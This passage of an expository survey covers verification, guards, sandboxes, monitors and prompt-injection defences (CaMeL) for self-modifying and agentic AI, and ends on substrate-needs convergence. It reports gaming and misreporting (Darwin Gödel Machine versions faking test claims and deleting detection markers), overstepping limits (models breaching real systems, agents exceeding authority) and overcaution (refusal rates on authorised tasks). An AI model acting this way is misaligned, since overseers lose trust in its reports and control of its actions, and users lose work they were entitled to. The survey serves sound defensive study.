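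2. One such statement is "deleting old_results is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that deleting "old_results" is safe, and the same goes for every other action.

A system that could justify this general trust would therefore approve everything, so its proofs of safety would not show that anything was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

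One way around it is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, but each successor's system is weaker than the last, so after ten rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several ways to avoid this weakening, but none was fully satisfactory.

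The obstacle applies only when an agent has to trust its successor's reasoning. If the server's interpreter accepts only two commands and the successor can't alter it, the agent can prove, without trusting any of the successor's proofs, that the successor will never delete a file outside the cache folder. An outside program could also check each new proof as it appears. People would still have to trust the checker, as they already do with any computer-checked proof.

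In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) thinks that researchers have paid too much attention to the Löbian obstacle. He sees it as one of many reasons why a proof can fail in practice, along with faulty software and models that don't match reality. That seems right for an agent that people can still test and replace, but less convincing if a single proof has to cover every future version.

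### Proofs about code that changes

Bukatin also reports that he found hardly any research on which properties of a self-modifying system stay the same. One example he doesn't list is *Certified Self-Modifying Code*, which Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published in 2007. Most methods for proving properties of programs assume that the code doesn't change while it runs, but the Kyoto script did change.

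Cai, Shao and Vaynberg drop the assumption and treat instructions as ordinary data in memory. In the notation of separation logic, if the cell at address x contains the instruction "add 1" and the program replaces it with "add 2", the step is

{x ↦ "add 1"} [x] := "add 2" {x ↦ "add 2"}.

When the program later reaches x, the proof uses the new instruction. The frame rule also applies, so rewriting this cell does not change the instructions in any other cell. The researchers checked in Coq that their method is sound and used the method to verify realistic examples, including programs that generate code as they run.

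The proof requires someone to describe in advance what the new code may be. A programmer who writes a code generator can usually do this, because she chose the rules it follows. Nobody can do this for an agent that invents its own tools, but the agent could supply a proof with each new tool, as in proof-carrying code. Learned weights are harder still, because training doesn't produce a description of what they will do.

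### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the proofs. It is a coding agent that edits its own code:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well.
2. A language model studies that agent's failures and suggests a change to its code.
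3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on the benchmark SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The language model's weights stayed the same, and only the code around the model changed, such as its tools for editing files. The experimenters ran every version in an isolated environment with a time limit.

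Bukatin describes an earlier experiment showing that such changes can also make a system worse. A program that calls a language model to improve answers was used to improve its own code. It got better with GPT-4, though by less each time, and worse with GPT-3.5.

Testing works only if the system can't tamper with the tests. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced false claims that they had run tests on their code. The researchers had the system try to reduce these false claims, which special markers in the log helped them detect. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers could see this because the change was in readable code and they had kept a record of every version, but a similar change in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

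Small risks also add up over many changes. If each new version that passes its tests has a 1% chance of containing a serious new fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 80 successive versions is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a more sweeping version of this point from Yampolskiy, who compares a safety guarantee for every future version to a perpetual motion machine. But the 55% assumes that every change carries a fresh risk. A limit that no version can alter, such as a restriction to a single folder, doesn't become less reliable with each new version.

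### Approving changes in advance

Software engineers have long used regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change to see whether anything has stopped working. They don't always need to repeat every test. If the administrator edits only the function that prints the clean-up report, and no other function uses it, she has little reason to retest the deletions.

Developers can't safely narrow the tests like this after retraining a model, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Betley's model would have shown nothing alarming on a test of general programming skill. Developers who repeat the same tests to choose between versions may also pick one that only did well by luck. If 20 versions are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers therefore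 need some test cases that played no part in the choice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal approach for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

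| Part of the plan | Example for software that detects strokes on brain scans |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the model on images from new types of scanner |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Use new, separate test scans, and release the update only if it detects at least 90% of strokes |
| Assessment of their impact | Consider whether accuracy might fall on older scanners, and how to detect this |

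The device has to keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use this plan to make it detect tumours as well. The protocol also gives each version its own statistical bound. If an update detects the stroke in 470 of 500 new test scans that show one, its detection rate in the test is 94%, and the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above roughly 92%. This assumes that later patients resemble those in the test.

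A similar plan could work for the server agent. It might allow retraining on users' complaints, provided each new version passes fresh tests on folders like "old_results", answers unrelated questions as well as the old version did, and keeps the same two commands. Bukatin suggests installing changes in a few copies first and keeping some older versions running, so that a bad update does less damage.

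Such a plan works only if the agent's job stays narrow enough for someone to list and test the permitted changes. If the agent gave itself a new command for moving files between servers, that change would fall outside the plan, and the old tests would provide no evidence about how the agent might use the command.

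## Guards placed outside a learned component

Suppose the server agent does give itself a command for moving files between servers. If all its commands must pass through a guard that accepts only deletions inside the cache folder, the new command fails. The administrator can be sure of this without retesting the agent.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast two ways of making a system with learned parts safe. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the learned component itself behave well, through training, testing and internal safeguards, and then rely on it. In the dependability perspective, they rely on the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can check by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability because strong assurance requires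 a detailed understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Many systems combine the two. For example, a company might train its agent to ask before deleting research and also block it from deleting anything outside one folder.

A simple guard has an advantage over a second AI that checks the first. Two AIs may both misjudge the same unusual folder, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates. But a guard of 50 lines may contain no faults at all. Let p be the chance that the agent issues a forbidden command during a job, and q the chance that the guard contains any fault. A guard without faults blocks every forbidden command, so

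P(a forbidden command gets through) ≤ p · q.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the result is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds even if the agent and the guard fail on the same jobs, because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on which job comes next. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed this argument in 2012. Its weak point is q, which engineers can't simply measure because it expresses how confident they are after checking the guard.

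### A simple controller in reserve

Blocking a command is not always safe, because a drone that receives no commands may keep flying in the same direction. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore adds a simple, verified controller that can do little more than brake and hover. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally flies the drone. A switch checks the drone's state many times a second and hands over to the simple controller before it is too late for braking to prevent an accident.

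Suppose the drone must not cross a line on the map. It is flying towards the line at 10 metres per second, and it can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. The switch checks its position every tenth of a second, so it has to allow for the worst that the complex controller could do before the next check:

1. If the drone accelerates for a tenth of a second, it travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 1.025 m.
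2. It is then flying at 10.5 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes 10.5² / (2 × 5) = 11.025 m.
4. The switch must therefore hand over if the line is less than 12.05 m away.

This keeps the drone behind the line whatever the complex controller does, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof. But the proof assumes that the position is accurate and the brakes work as described. If a tailwind reduced the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone could overshoot the line by nearly 3 metres.

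In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller was based on the control rules of the older 747.

### Shields

A Simplex switch takes control away from the learned component, whereas a shield replaces or rules out individual actions. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Designers write a rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings, and a program uses them to work out which actions are safe in each state.

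Suppose an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank, which must never overflow. The open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and, to protect the pump, it must stay open for at least 3 seconds. The program works backwards:

1. It marks every state in which the tank has overflowed as unsafe.
2. It marks a state as unsafe if every available action could lead to an unsafe state. For example, if the valve must stay open for another second, any level above 98 litres is unsafe.
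3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more unsafe states. With two seconds left the limit is 96 litres, and with three it is 94.
4. In each remaining state, it allows only actions that can't lead to an unsafe one.

The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. A guard that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open it at 95 litres, and the tank could then overflow before anyone could close the valve. The shield also works during training, so the agent can learn by trial and error without flooding the room.

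As with Simplex, the guarantee depends on the model. The calculation also has to cover every state, and the number of states grows very quickly as designers add detail, so a shield is much better suited to a simple system such as a tank than to a complex setting such as an office.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider examined a guard that watches a single run of a program and can stop it at any step. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Let P be the set of runs that obey the rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Then P must satisfy

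σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, every run that starts with σ[..i] is outside P.

The monitor can base a decision to stop a run only on the steps up to that point. If it stops a run that could still have obeyed the rule, it may have stopped a good run. Some bad runs never reach a step after which obeying the rule is impossible, so the monitor never has enough evidence to justify stopping them.

| Rule for the server agent | Can a monitor enforce it? |
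|---|---|
| Never delete a file outside the cache folder | Yes, by stopping the agent just before the deletion |
| Never send an email after reading a private file | Yes, if it remembers whether the agent has read one |
| Report the deletions eventually | No, because the report could always come later |
| Reveal nothing about the private file | No, because this depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different |

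The monitor can enforce the rule about emails in place of the last rule. If the agent sends no emails after reading the file, its emails can't reveal the file's contents, although the monitor will also block harmless emails. Adding a deadline to the report helps less. A report that is more than an hour late breaks the rule at a definite point, but stopping the agent after 59 minutes doesn't produce a report.

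Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only stop a run. A guard that can also act, for example by writing the report from the log, can enforce more policies.

### Guards that have to recognise things

The rule "Never delete a finished study" meets Schneider's condition, since the deletion happens at a definite moment. But a guard can enforce the rule only if it can identify which folders hold finished studies. That probably takes another language model, whereas checking whether a file is in the cache folder takes one line of code.

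Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty in vehicles. A drone's position comes from a conventional navigation system, so its guard needs no learned component. A guard for a self-driving car can use ordinary physics to check whether the planned path would hit a pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrians' positions, which usually come from a neural network that interprets camera images and other sensor data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that would hit them.

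This kind of error contributed to a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path.

Engineers can avoid learned perception by using a cruder guard, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a guard covers only some kinds of collision and may brake sharply for a cardboard box. They suggest adding a second learned system between the main one and the guard, with its own sensors if possible, to avoid hazards earlier. Nobody could prove that this second system works, but it would make emergency braking rarer, and the simple guard would remain if the second system failed. Nuclear plants similarly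 use one system to keep the reactor within its limits so that the shutdown system rarely has to act.

Changing the task may be easier. A driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. Similarly, the administrator could keep finished studies on a disk the agent can't reach, so the guard would never have to identify them.

### A definition of the actions to check

An agent based on a language model produces a lot of text, most of which changes nothing outside the model. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the actions that a guard should check. The paper is about insuring agents, so a contract lists the external things that matter, such as databases, payments, permissions and messages to other people. Let s be the state of these things after the next step, let a be an action, and let ∅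 be doing nothing. The action is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions:

1. P(s | do(a)) ≠ P(s | do(∅)) for at least one item on the list. In words, carrying out the action changes how likely the item is to end up in some state.
2. The agent can't undo the change by itself, freely and immediately, within the limits on time and cost in the contract.

Deleting "old_results" meets both conditions if the contract covers the server's files. Creating an empty temporary file usually doesn't, since the agent can delete it straight away. An email that the administrator asked for counts, so this definition is closer to the programming sense of "side effect" than to the sense of an unintended effect. The false answer "old_results is a duplicate" doesn't count, because Chen excludes generating text, even though someone may act on the answer.

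The contract fixes a safe default for each action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The guard estimates an upper limit on how much riskier the action is than its default, and allows the action only if this limit fits within the remaining risk budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and three actions have limits of 4, 5 and 3. The guard allows the first two, which leaves 1, and replaces the third with its default. If all the estimates are correct, the total extra risk can't exceed 10.

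The comparison with a default resembles an impact penalty, but the agent isn't allowed to exceed the budget, however large the reward. The proof is simple, but the estimates are hard to produce because they have to be reliable even when the agent chooses its actions in response to them.

### Sandboxes and permissions

In practice, most guards for these agents rely on lists of permissions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common design with three steps. On the server, it could work like this:

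1. Block any command on a "deny" list, such as formatting the disk, even if another rule would permit it.
2. Run any command on an "allow" list, such as listing files or deleting something from the cache.
3. Ask the administrator about everything else.

If the "allow" list is too short, the administrator may get used to approving everything, as OpenAI warned. If it is too long, harmful commands run without anyone seeing them.

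A sandbox limits the damage from such mistakes. It is an environment that uses process isolation or similar methods to let the agent reach only what its operator has put there. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of limits. The inner layers restrict files and network connections, and the outer ones restrict how often the agent may call a service and how much it may spend. A bad command that the administrator approved could then affect only the files in the sandbox. However, the agent can do less in a sandbox. Without a network connection, for example, it can't download a tool that it needs.

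All these layers depend on their settings. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, so the models could reach real systems. The research organisation METR reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. A correct proof about a sandbox's code would not cover a wrong setting. Settings, like the permissions on PocketOS's access token, are among the proof's assumptions, and someone has to check them on the actual system.

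### CaMeL

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. CaMeL, a guard that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, limits what the hidden instructions can achieve. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

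CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter. Suppose the administrator asks the agent to send a disk report to the person named in it:

1. The "privileged" model sees her request but not the report. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
report  = read_file("disk_report.txt")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the owner's address", report)
send_email(address, report)
```

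2. The interpreter runs the program. It passes the report to the "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from an untrusted file.
4. Before each call to a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy might say that the agent may email a report only to people who are already allowed to read it.

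If the report contains the sentence "delete old_results", nothing happens, because the program has no command for deleting files and the model that wrote the program was never given the sentence. An attacker could still put a false address in the report, so the policy in the last step is necessary.

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this to mean that the agent follows a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Data from outside can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. This protects against attackers but not against the agent's own mistakes. If the administrator asks for 50 GB of disk space and the privileged model writes a plan that deletes "old_results", CaMeL will carry out the deletion unless a policy forbids it.

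Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger reduction in 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to solve together. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had turned off the policies on data, so the separation alone caused this drop. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any of the data. The researchers had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns to get reasonable results.

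CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not automatically extend to a group of agents that use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues restore the guarantee with an extended version that keeps the labels on data when one agent passes it to another. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the extended version. The extended version reduced the completion rate on the industrial tasks by 3.2 percentage points more than ordinary CaMeL did.

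### Permitted actions that combine into harm

A guard that judges each command separately can approve every step of a harmful plan. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with an agent that investigates alerts for a security team and can cut a computer off from the network. They wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants. In one variant, the agent cuts off a computer before confirming that it is the right one. In another, the agent opens an incident ticket but never resolves it or passes it on.

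Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent takes any action. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, and a tool called a model checker examines every path through it. The rule about tickets looks like this:

AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the language model can use it to repair the plan.

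CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL's separate checks can't express, so the score is weak evidence of how often such plans occur. Five of the seven violations happen at a specific command, so a monitor that kept a record of earlier commands could have stopped them. In the other two, the agent omits a required step. A monitor would detect the omission only at the end of the run, whereas CaMeLoT can detect it from the plan.

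Checking a plan in advance has limits too. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only when the agent runs, such as who can currently read a file. This approach also requires the agent to write a complete plan first, which the server agent does not do.

Harm can also build up across agents. Suppose three agents clean the online shop's picture cache, and each is allowed to delete up to 2,000 pictures an hour. Recreating 6,000 pictures takes up to 0.3 × 6,000 = 1,800 seconds of processing, three times the site's spare capacity, so the site slows down even though every agent has kept to its limit.

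Chen charges each action according to the running total of exposure. If Φ(E) is the charge for a total exposure of E, an action that raises the total from E to E + e is charged Φ(E + e) − Φ(E). For example, if Φ(E) = E², one action of size 3 is charged 9. Three actions of size 1 are charged 1, 3 and 5, which also adds up to 9, so splitting a large action into small ones gains nothing. But if each small action goes through a separate account that starts at zero, each is charged only 1. The designer therefore has to make sure that related agents, sessions and companies share one account, because, as Chen notes, the mathematics doesn't do this automatically.

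### How well agents keep within their authority

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly in part because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Several research groups have measured similar behaviour in other models this year.

An agent can avoid ever exceeding its authority by refusing every task, so *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals as well as violations. It used four versions of each of 1,000 workflows, varying whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission for it. On a server, for example, deleting a folder called "payroll_backup" might look risky even though its owner has approved it, while tidying up "temp" might look routine even though the folder belongs to someone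 else. The agent often discovers such facts only while it works. The tools were simulated, and language models scored the runs, with human reviewers checking a sample.

| Model | Completed risky-looking tasks it had permission for | Blocked routine-looking actions it had no permission for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
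| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

None of the 17 systems did well on both measures. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that it reacts strongly to how a task looks and much less to whether anyone has authorised it.

Yang and colleagues then trained a smaller model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before its next action. Across ten systems, this raised the completion rate for authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the blocking rate for unauthorised actions by 5.4 points. With this help, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, about twice as many as before, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain all of its earlier failures. But its safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The results are evidence that the corrector improves behaviour, but they don't guarantee it, because the corrector is itself a learned component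 and the agent can still act badly on the corrected reasoning.

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tried written rules instead. They condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. Each rule covers when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and the alternative action. The agent receives only the rules relevant to its current instruction. Dai and Wang then tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, each with one step designed to provoke a mistake. They ran the tasks three times with the rules and three times without.

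AgentGuard adds instructions for the model to read but doesn't change the agent's permissions or block any command, so despite its name it is not a guard in the sense used here. With it, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or invented results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of successfully completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, although the agent sometimes refused legitimate work.

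Another approach is to teach agents what their tools do. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool as pure, read, write or destructive, much as an effect system labels functions. A tool is destructive if its effects can't be undone, as with sending an email. The agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive tool, and a program can check this from the record of the agent's calls. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests.

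Training raised the model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on harder tasks that included new kinds, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never used. But the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the new tools. The model seems to have tied it to the names of particular tools, and adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

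If tools were accurately labeled as destructive or not, a guard written as ordinary software could hold every call to a destructive tool, including a new one, until the user confirms it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as destructive, but the label is only a hint.

### Tests that overlook extra changes

Success rates can hide side effects if the program that scores an agent checks only for the requested result. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the scoring programs, or verifiers, of two widely used benchmarks. A correct run has to make the requested change (the postcondition) and leave everything else alone (the frame condition, named after the frame problem).

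Abrich took runs that completed a task correctly and edited them by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, and others added an unrequested change. A separate check of the stored data confirmed what each edited run had done.

In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, one task is to request money from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. AppWorld's verifier passed a run that sent one colleague the same request twice. Abrich repeated the last change in 48 tasks and confirmed six cases in which the verifier accepted a harmful repeat. In WorkArena, agents fill in business forms. When its verifier checked each run once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had been edited to fill in an extra field. However, neither verifier passed any run that Abrich confirmed to have missing or incorrect work.

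The short AppWorld repair counted the new payment requests, or the new songs in a music task, and this was enough to reject all six duplicates and still accept the six correct runs. Abrich had read the verifiers' code before designing the edits, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss.

The same verifiers also supply rewards for training. Three published training methods use the set of tasks that includes the dinner, and their scoring gives a run with a duplicate request the same full reward as a correct run. An agent trained this way could get better at requesting the money without learning to ask only once.

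## Whether the long-run side effects of a learning AI can be controlled at all

If the server agent picks up a bad habit, the administrator can cut its permissions, retrain it or switch it off, partly because it depends on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. Substrate-needs convergence is a theory about AI that no longer depends on people. Will Petillo's introduction, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, limits the theory to systems complete enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. The server agent is not such a system, but an AI that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would be. The theory's supporters claim that no self-sufficient system could stay compatible with biological life, however well people designed it, and conclude that nobody should build one.

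Forrest Landry developed the argument. Remmelt Ellen put it into terms more familiar to AI safety researchers, in essays such as *The Control Problem*, and Petillo condensed it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Some supporters call the theory provable. Petillo tries to show that it is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true.

### Nine steps

In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

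1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of the AI's parts will eventually favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
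5. Protecting the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best serve their own needs replace the others.
7. The physical needs of machines and of biological life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

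The first two steps are the easiest to accept, since sensors are noisy and every model leaves something out. The next two treat the AI as a population of parts that vary and are copied. Variation could come from a cosmic ray that flips a bit, from newly learned code, or from an old component connected in a new way. Petillo compares the result to cancer, where the immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but a few escape and may kill the body.

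Suppose an AI has 1,000 factories that build more factories, and the number grows by 10% a year. A fault in one factory's software makes that factory and all its copies increase in number by 20% a year instead. The ratio of altered to normal factories starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year, so the altered ones make up half the total after about 80 years, though nobody planned this and the AI may not have detected it.

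Now suppose inspectors find and repair one in ten altered factories each year. The altered group then grows by only 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and its share of the total shrinks. Faster-growing variants therefore don't always take over, and inspectors can keep control even if they miss nine in ten altered factories each year. The fifth step holds only if some variants escape nearly all inspection or spread much faster than these do.

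Petillo considers it uncontroversial that machines and living things have incompatible needs, because making silicon chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But chip factories already keep those conditions indoors, which lets them operate near towns. One critic adds that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that a population of parts can't just decide to leave Earth, and that any parts left behind would keep growing. His reply assumes that nothing could limit that growth, so it also depends on the fifth step.

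### Explicit goals and implicit needs

AI safety researchers worry that an AI with almost any goal might seek money, computing power or protection from shutdown, because these would help it reach the goal. They call this instrumental convergence, and it results from optimisation inside the system for explicit goals. *The convergent dynamic we missed* presents substrate-needs convergence as its hidden complement, which results from selection outside the system for implicit needs, meaning whatever helps a part continue to exist.

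For example, suppose the AI closes factories that report many faults. If it planned to keep a factory open by hiding the factory's faults, people might discover the plan by reading its reasoning. But a factory with a broken fault detector would also report few faults and stay open. If the AI then copied its surviving factories, it would copy the broken detector too, and faults would go unreported without any plan for people to discover.

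Ellen therefore uses the word "needs" and avoids "incentive" and "motive". He points out that small dinosaurs didn't grow feather-like structures in order to fly, but selection later favoured those that helped with gliding. Similarly, he thinks an AI could sincerely pursue human-friendly goals while selection changed the machinery that carries them out. Petillo adds that these implicit needs would eventually override the explicit goals wherever the two conflict.

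### Whether the control needed exceeds the control available

Supporters and critics agree that the fifth step is the main point of dispute. Petillo describes the gap between necessary and possible control as a difference in kind, so extra computing power wouldn't close it. He doesn't prove this, but illustrates it with two examples of prediction. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random movements of its atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict for long because small errors grow. If the world is more like the three bodies, even an excellent model's predictions will soon be wrong.

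Suppose an error in an AI's prediction starts at one millionth of the quantity being predicted and doubles every day. After log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 days, the error is as large as the quantity itself. An AI that measured everything a thousand times more precisely would gain only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 more days, so a large increase in ability could bring only a small increase in how far ahead the AI can predict.

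Controlling something doesn't always require predicting it far ahead, however. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point in space where small deviations from its path tend to grow. Its operators correct the path every few weeks, so they don't need an accurate forecast for the next ten years. If a deviation grows by a factor g between checks and each correction removes a fraction k of it, it shrinks over time when

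g · (1 − k) < 1.

With g = 2, removing slightly more than half of the deviation each time is enough. The factory inspectors likewise succeeded because they removed altered factories faster than selection increased their share.

Ellen's version of the argument partly avoids this objection by comparing two sets of effects. Selection can act on any effect that helps a component persist, while a control system can act only on effects it can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. If selection favours an effect that nobody can detect, k = 0 for that effect and it can spread unopposed.

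Such effects plausibly exist, but Ellen's argument also depends on some of them being lethal and impossible to stop by other means. A control system can sometimes limit an effect without detecting its cause. For example, if the factories can draw only a fixed amount of electricity, their total growth is limited whatever faults their software contains. Supporters of the argument can answer that a self-sustaining AI would also maintain the electricity supply, so selection could act on the limit itself. The dispute is then whether any limit can stay fixed while everything around it changes, which resembles the problem of finding proofs that still hold after an AI modifies itself.

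The law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory that W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, seems to support Ellen. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heating system that is too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. It adds that control depends on what a system will do rather than what it could do. By that standard, an AI that could inspect its factories properly but doesn't is not in control of them. But Ashby's law doesn't imply that every controller must lack the responses it needs.

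*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses the same law in a mathematical model of when people keep or lose control. A "gate" that guards an AI needs three things. It must distinguish enough kinds of behaviour, respond quickly enough, and be able to act against the interests of the system it guards. The model measures the variety of behaviour the gate must cover as

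Vₐ = log₂(1 + M·S),

where M is the size of the space of tasks and S, between 0 and 1, is the AI's capability. If M is a million, raising S from 0.5 to 1 raises Vₐ from 18.9 to 19.9. An increase of 1 still means about twice as many behaviours to distinguish, but Vₐ can't exceed log₂(1 + M). This ceiling exists because the model fixes M. Supporters of substrate-needs convergence assume that a self-sustaining AI keeps meeting new environments, so they would probably reject it.

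The model also treats keeping and losing control as two stable states with a band between them. Regaining control could therefore be harder than keeping it, which fits the theory's view that AI is pulled towards a dangerous state. But control is also a stable state in this model, so losing it isn't inevitable.

### Two views of control

Petillo later suggested that the two sides were thinking about different kinds of control. In what he calls the "wide-to-narrow" view, designers understand a field, choose a purpose within it and try to keep their machine to that purpose. In the "narrow-to-wide" view, designers understand only a small part of reality, and the question is whether they can foresee how their machine will change the rest and how those changes will affect the machine and its makers.

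Aircraft engineers have done well at the first kind of control, since their planes rarely crash. They have made much less effort to foresee what jet travel does to society. The plough, Petillo's other example, gave its users the extra food they wanted, but it also contributed to dense populations, social classes and large wars, which then influenced later inventions.

Both questions arise with the server agent. Keeping it to its purpose might mean ensuring that it deletes only cache files. Foreseeing its wider effects might mean predicting what software companies do once such agents are common. They might let their programs leave more files behind because clean-up now takes little effort. Later agents would then train on cluttered servers and learn to delete more freely. A guard could block every forbidden deletion without affecting this process.

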